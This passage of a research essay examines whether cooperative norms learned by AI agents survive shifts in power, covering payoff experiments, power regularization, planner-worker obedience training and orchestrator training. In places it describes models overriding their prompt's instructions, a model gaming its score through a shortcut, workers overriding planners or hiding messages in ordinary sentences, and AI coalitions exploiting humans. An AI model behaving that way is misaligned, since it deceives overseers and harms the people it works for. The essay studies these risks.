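Helping therefore increases an agent's reward when its share of the team reward, α, is greater than 0.35 + *k*. If *k* is 0.10, an agent with a 50% share gets 0.55 by helping and 0.50 by not helping. An agent with a 40% share gets 0.45 by helping, a loss of 0.05. The pair gains in both cases, because the agent gives up 0.45 to produce a team reward of 1. The partner cannot find the unsafe option itself, so it cannot prevent the agent from keeping the 0.35 and gaining at its expense.

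Malenfant varied the share and the cost and collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models. In 1,395 of these, helping meant a private loss.

| Model | Helped at a private loss | Helped when the loss was only 0.05 | Helped when it paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 0% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 66.9% | 99.5% |
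| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

The share at which GPT-5.6 Sol began to help differed from the formula's boundary by an average of only 0.013. Fable 5 helped almost regardless of what it earned. It answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so bad arithmetic does not explain this. In one explanation, it wrote that not helping would earn it 0.05 more and refused to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain".

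Opus 4.8's behavior is harder to interpret. It helped in about 15% of decisions when the loss was 0.05, but in about 59% when the loss was larger. A model that weighed its own loss against its partner's benefit should have helped less often when the loss was larger.

The prompt told the models to maximise their private payoff. Sol did so, while Fable and Opus often overrode the instruction. Sol's results therefore do not show what it would do if it could choose its own goal.

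### The same game with a live partner

The models behaved differently when copies of the same model played both parts and shared the reward equally. With *k* at 0.10, Sol helped every time, and all of its pairs succeeded. Opus helped in 90% of cases, and 78% of its pairs succeeded. Fable helped in only 27%, and none of its pairs succeeded, although helping now left a model better off if its partner did its part.

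Sol also became more generous. With *k* at 0.20, an agent whose partner will help gets 0.45 by helping too and 0.50 by keeping the small task. Sol still helped in 78% of cases, possibly because it compared the 0.45 each agent earns when both help with the 0.35 each earns when neither does.

Sol's selfishness and Fable's generosity with the scripted partner did not carry over to a live partner, so neither counts as a disposition. Group size also mattered. In groups of ten, Opus helped in only 15% of cases, while Sol helped in 96%.

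Malenfant also tested whether models could learn to help by revising their own instructions. When Muse Spark revised its instructions to raise the overall score, its success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of cases in which it helped fell from 51% to 0.3%. It had learned that the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so each agent could avoid it without a warning. When Malenfant removed this regularity, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. He then used a method called CREDIT, which rewards a search for the unsafe option only if it leads to a better result than not searching would have. With the resulting instructions, Muse helped every time and succeeded under all three arrangements.

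## Whether learned norms survive a change of power, and how training could be altered

An agent that trained only among equals and shares with all of them may have learned to cooperate with everyone, or only with those who can retaliate. Every equal can retaliate, so the two rules produce the same actions and earn the same reward until the agent meets someone too weak to do so.

Colnaghi and colleagues' model has the same ambiguity because two of the four rules that reciprocate with equals defect against the weak. The agent might also have no rule about cooperation and work out each time which action benefits it most. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this in Malenfant's helping game when the prompt told it to maximise its own payoff.

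### Why reciprocity might not protect people

Reciprocity protects a partner only to the extent that the partner's retaliation hurts the other player. As the example with Grim showed, a strong player that loses nothing under retaliation has no reason to cooperate. People could be in the weak position with a far stronger AI system. If the system could run its own power stations and factories, it would lose little when people stopped working with it. This argument is much weaker for systems that still need people for electricity, repairs and money.

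Other AI systems might punish one another for cheating but ignore harm to people. One commenter on Millidge's talk saw no good reason to be confident that coalitions of AI systems would include humans. A reply, apparently from Millidge, accepted that cooperation among AI systems need not involve humans.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) shows that cooperation and exploitation can be closely related. The researchers first trained an agent against a varied pool of simple strategies, which taught it to adapt to its partner during a game. They then fixed its weights and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned extortion, forcing the first agent into unfair cooperation by exploiting that agent's tendency to adapt. When two extorting agents trained against each other, they came to cooperate.

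Each of those two agents had a partner that was also learning and could push back. If they met the original fixed agent again, they might cooperate with it or go back to extorting it. This would be an easy, small-scale test of whether agents that learn to cooperate with equals also cooperate with weaker agents.

### Habits that outlast their reasons

The main reply to this worry is that training may produce a simple habit that continues after it no longer benefits the agent. A comment on *AI and Evolution* quotes the philosopher Richard Joyce, who pointed out that evolution produces psychological mechanisms and that "the output of an adaptation need not be adaptive". For example, people tip waiters in cities they will never visit again. Similarly, an agent that trains only among equals never meets others that differ in their ability to retaliate. Its reward doesn't teach it to check for that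 ability, so it may learn the simpler rule, which is to share.

Millidge's rules of thumb are habits of this kind. But in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the published version of his talk, he adds that AI systems might be able to calculate what to do in each case instead. They would then have no values in this sense, and would just keep working out the best time to defect.

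The commenter who compared such habits to a child asking for lifts thinks they are fragile even in agents without great intelligence. People constantly change habits that stop being useful. For example, someone who has walked the same way for decades walks differently as soon as they put on high heels. The commenter thinks drives such as the desire for real friendship, which people value for its own sake, are much more robust.

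How well the objection applies depends on whether the agent is still learning. Further training can overwrite the habit, as it did with the initially cooperative models in Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. If a finished model's weights are fixed, its habit could last as long as people use the model, unless the model can work out during a conversation that the habit no longer benefits it. More capable models are better at this, so fixed weights offer the least reassurance about the systems that would be far stronger than people.

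Evidence from animals and people does not establish whether learned norms survive a change of power. The Forest Troop baboons' mild habits outlasted the males that began them, but the shortage of males also lasted and may have sustained those habits. People often follow different norms when their setting changes.

### Training a worker to obey

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a way to use unequal power during training. One agent, the planner, receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated for it to do alone. A second agent, the worker, earns the same reward but never sees the instructions. It gets only short commands or feedback from the planner, so it has to pay attention to what the planner wants.

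The instructions and the planner's reward change during each episode, which gives the worker a reason to keep listening. Each worker also trains with many planners so that it does not learn to obey only one. Ngo hoped that with enough variety, any selfish goal a worker learned would do worse than obedience in at least some tasks. The worker would then have no goal except carrying out the goals of others.

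The worker obeys because the planner knows something the worker needs to know. Ngo noted that a worker that is more intelligent than its planner, and sees more, may sometimes do better by overriding the planner. An AI system much more capable than its users would often be in that position. The training would therefore have the same problem as training among equals, because a worker that had learned to obey its planner would look the same during training as one that had learned to obey whoever is better informed.

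Ngo also warned that workers might learn to obey other artificial agents but not humans. One reader added that the planner and worker could drift away from English, or hide messages in normal-looking sentences. Obedience is different from restraint, since a perfectly obedient worker would help its planner exploit a third party. Ngo acknowledged that the idea might not work and reported no experiment.

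### Penalising power

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, tried to discourage concentrated power directly. They define agent *j*'s power over agent *i* as the amount *i* would lose if *j* did its worst for a single step and then went back to normal. If $V_i$ is the total reward *i* can expect when *j* behaves as usual, and $V_i(a_j)$ is what it can expect if *j* takes action $a_j$ now,

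$$\text{power}_{j \to i} = V_i - \min_{a_j} V_i(a_j)$$

With two agents, each learns to maximise the sum, over all steps, of its task reward minus λ times the power its partner has over it. In the smallest example, one action earns 3 points unless the partner attacks, in which case it earns nothing. A safer action earns 2 whatever the partner does. The first action is worth 3 − 3λ and the second is worth 2, so the agent should choose the safer one when λ is above 1/3.

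Li and Dennis trained agents towards this objective in two ways. The first, Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), replaces the partner's action at each step, with probability λ, with a harmful one chosen by an adversary that is learning to do damage. The second, Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM), estimates at every step how much harm the partner could do and subtracts λ times that amount from the reward. PRIM gives a steadier signal than SBPR, but it requires a simulator that can go back and try a different action.

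They tested both in a simulated kitchen where one cook handles onions and the other tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks produce nine soups if one of them uses a shared pot in the middle and the other uses its own, more distant pot. But the second cook can then ruin the first one's soup with one wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight soups and neither can interfere with the other. In a second version, mixing the ingredients causes an explosion and a 100,000-point penalty.

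| Game | Training | Task reward | Power over first agent | Power over second agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen (λ = 0.25) | Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Kitchen | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Kitchen | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion (λ = 0.0001) | Task reward only | 104.7 | 140,000 | 242,000 |
| Explosion | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,000 | 78,000 |
| Explosion | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

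In the kitchen, PRIM cut the agents' power over each other by about 60% and lowered the task reward by 10%. SBPR hardly reduced total power in the explosion game. With λ at 0.0001 and games of 105 steps, the adversary would act in only about one game in 95, so the agents rarely saw the danger.

These results show that agents can learn to give up some output so that one failure does less damage. They provide little evidence about exploitation, because both cooks had the same reward and neither could gain by harming the other. The mathematics also covers agents with separate rewards, but Li and Dennis did not test such agents.

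If each agent has its own reward, the penalty could backfire. It applies to the agent exposed to another's power, so each agent learns to reduce its own vulnerability. In Gathering, a player could do this by knocking out its rival, which cannot shoot while it is out. To discourage domination, the penalty would have to apply to the agent that holds the power.

The definition of power would also need to change. It compares the worst an agent could do with what it already does, so a king who always takes everything has no measured power, because he cannot make things worse. Comparing his worst action with his best would avoid this.

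*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) builds the weaker party's power into the agent's goal. Its AI agent tries to maximise measures of people's long-term power, meaning their ability to bring about whatever they might turn out to want. The agent needs a model of the world that it can plan with, but it does not need to know what people want.

### Rotating roles and giving the weak options

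Designers could also make agents take turns in the strong and weak positions. Suppose the strong player in each round chooses between sharing, which gives both players 3, and taking, which gives it 5 and the other player nothing. If the roles never change, taking always pays. Now let the same two players swap roles every round, and suppose that a player who has once lost out takes whenever it is strong. Sharing is then at least as good as taking when

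$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge \frac{5}{1-\delta^2}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Here δ is again the chance of another round. Rotation works in this example because the victim remembers what happened and will later have power. If agents swap roles but get a new partner each time who knows nothing of the past, taking still earns 5 and sharing earns 3. A naive learner in the strong role would then learn to take, even if it had often been a victim in other games. Even when rotation works, the agent may have learned only to be careful with anyone who could be strong later.

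Allowing weak agents to leave or join forces has a similar limit. A strong agent that has learned to give partners only enough to keep them from leaving will give nothing to a partner that cannot leave.

Training with many different levels of power could even make this worse. An agent that meets partners with good, poor and no alternatives gets practice at telling them apart, and if it is selfish, it earns more by taking from those it can safely exploit. Eshuijs and colleagues' models learned to distinguish susceptible users from others in a similar way. Training only among equals avoids teaching that distinction, but designers then don't know how the agent will treat a weaker partner. It may be safer to train among equals and keep the unequal games for testing, unless designers also change what the agents are rewarded for.

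### Partners who can never repay

Training could also include partners that can never return a favour or retaliate, such as a simulated animal, so that agents learn kindness without expecting anything back. This helps only if the reward depends on what happens to the partner, as it did when Haeri and colleagues' fast agents learned to help the slow one. Otherwise, the agent gains nothing by being kind and will learn to take anything worth taking from the partner.

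Agents that care about everyone unconditionally can be exploited. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) gave simulated agents a fixed degree of concern for their partner's payoff and let them interact for 100 rounds. When two agents differed in empathy, the less empathic one earned more, and its advantage grew with the difference. Better predictions of the partner's behaviour did not prevent this, because an agent whose concern is fixed cannot withdraw cooperation from an exploiter.

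A more robust agent would stop helping partners that exploit it and continue helping those too weak to repay. It would have to distinguish partners that cannot repay from those that choose not to, and exploiters would have a reason to pretend to be helpless. Designers could train for this by putting both kinds of partner in the same game, but the agent's concern for the helpless would still come from the reward the designers chose, not from the group's power structure.

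### Lead models and their subagents

Some developers already train language models in a hierarchy, in which a lead model, or orchestrator, divides a task among subagents that work in parallel. The lead has a great deal of control over the subagents. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models delegate in this way, describes the lead as creating each subagent and choosing its role, its underlying model, its tools and what it is told.

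*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, found only one industrial developer in its sample that had publicly disclosed training its orchestrator by reinforcement learning: Moonshot, with its Kimi models. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the system to a football team in which only the coach trains and the players are frozen. Freezing the subagents avoids having to decide which of them deserves credit for the result. In Kimi K2.5, the orchestrator is rewarded for the quality of the result, with bonuses for creating subagents and for subtasks they complete. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training. K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents, and according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, the current version can direct up to 300.

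Subagents can also learn. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), the lead and the subagents are separate models, and the training updates each on its own rewards. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, used one set of weights for both positions in a system that answers difficult research questions. The only team reward is for a correct final answer, and the lead learns from it directly. For each subagent, a separate judge first rates the report it sent back:

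| Judge's rating of the report | If the team did better than average | If the team did worse than average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | Strengthen the subagent's behaviour | No change |
| Neutral | Strengthen it | Weaken it |
| Harmful | No change | Weaken it |

A subagent that did useful work is therefore not penalized for the lead's mistakes. Compared with giving every agent the same credit, this raised accuracy on BrowseComp, a web-research test, by 2.49 percentage points and cut the number of steps on the slowest path through the work by 24.5%.

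Using the same weights for the lead and its subagents resembles role rotation, but the two positions have no conflict of interest because a subagent has no payoff of its own that the lead could take. A subagent may do badly if the lead gives it poor instructions, but this also tends to lower the lead's own reward. Training a model to direct others is therefore not the same as training it to exploit them, and the hierarchy alone is weak evidence that a lead model will mistreat anyone.

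It could still have side effects. A model that treated other agents as tools throughout training might treat a weaker agent with its own interests, or a person, the same way. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this. Wu and colleagues report accuracy, cost, speed and how often subagents' reports were helpful or harmful, which are natural measures for a research tool but don't test for this effect.

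*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) may already provide a suitable test. It gives one agent real leverage over another, including control over deadlines and the authority to file binding records against it or against a named human. The tool descriptions read like ordinary ones, so they do not prompt the agent to use the tools as threats. The test measures how well a model can coerce when it has the means. To look for side effects of training a model as a lead, researchers could give it tasks that do not ask for coercion, before and after that training, and count how often it uses the same leverage anyway.

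### The missing experiment

To find out whether unequal power during training creates a disposition to exploit, researchers would have to train copies of the same model under equal and unequal power and then test every copy in both settings. The games should differ only in who can harm whom. For example, give two players 10 points each per round and let them take points from each other, with half of whatever they take going to waste. The total they could take is 8 points in both versions:

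| | Equal power | Unequal power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most each player can take | 4 and 4 | 8 and 0 |
| Final scores if nobody takes | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Final scores if both take all they can | 8 and 8 | 14 and 2 |
| Total if both take all they can | 16 | 16 |

In both versions, each point taken gives the taker half a point and reduces the pair's total by half a point, so taking is equally rewarding and equally wasteful per point. One group of copies would train as equals, a second always in the strong position, a third always in the weak position and a fourth in alternating roles. A fifth group should earn the same rewards as the strong group by taking points from a store that nobody owns. Without this fifth group, researchers could mistake a general habit of taking for a habit of exploiting the weak.

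After training, the researchers would fix the weights and test every copy in all three positions with unfamiliar partners, some of which never retaliate. They would also test the copies on unrelated tasks, such as bargaining, dividing work or advising someone who is easily misled. In 2020, Ngo suggested a similar safety test that would place agents in new environments with unfamiliar AIs trained in very different ways. The players should have neutral names, as in the control condition of *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, so that models do not act out what they have read about kings.

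| Result | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| All groups behave alike when they hold the same position | Exploitation is a role effect |
| The strong group takes more than the others, but only in the game it trained on | Training produced a narrow habit |
| The strong group also takes more among equals and exploits weaker parties in unrelated tasks | Training produced a disposition to exploit |
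| The equal group shares with equals and takes everything from the weak | It learned reciprocity, not general restraint |
| The group with no victims later takes as much from partners as the strong group | Rewarded taking was enough, without a weaker partner |

Each group would need several training runs, since two of Piche and colleagues' eight reciprocating models turned greedy in one game for no obvious reason. Researchers could then test directly whether habits outlast their incentives by resuming training in a new position and counting how many steps the old behaviour takes to disappear. Repeating the experiment with small networks trained from scratch would help separate the effects of this training from what language models have learned from human text.

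As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether learned norms survive a change of power. Perolat and colleagues trained orchard players in one setting where only one of twelve had a beam and another where everyone did, but did not move players between the two. The extortion experiment did move agents from a partner with fixed weights to one that was also learning, but it kept training them after the move, so it showed what they learned next, not what they had carried over. Cost is probably not the main obstacle, since Piche and colleagues trained small open models many times on games of similar complexity.
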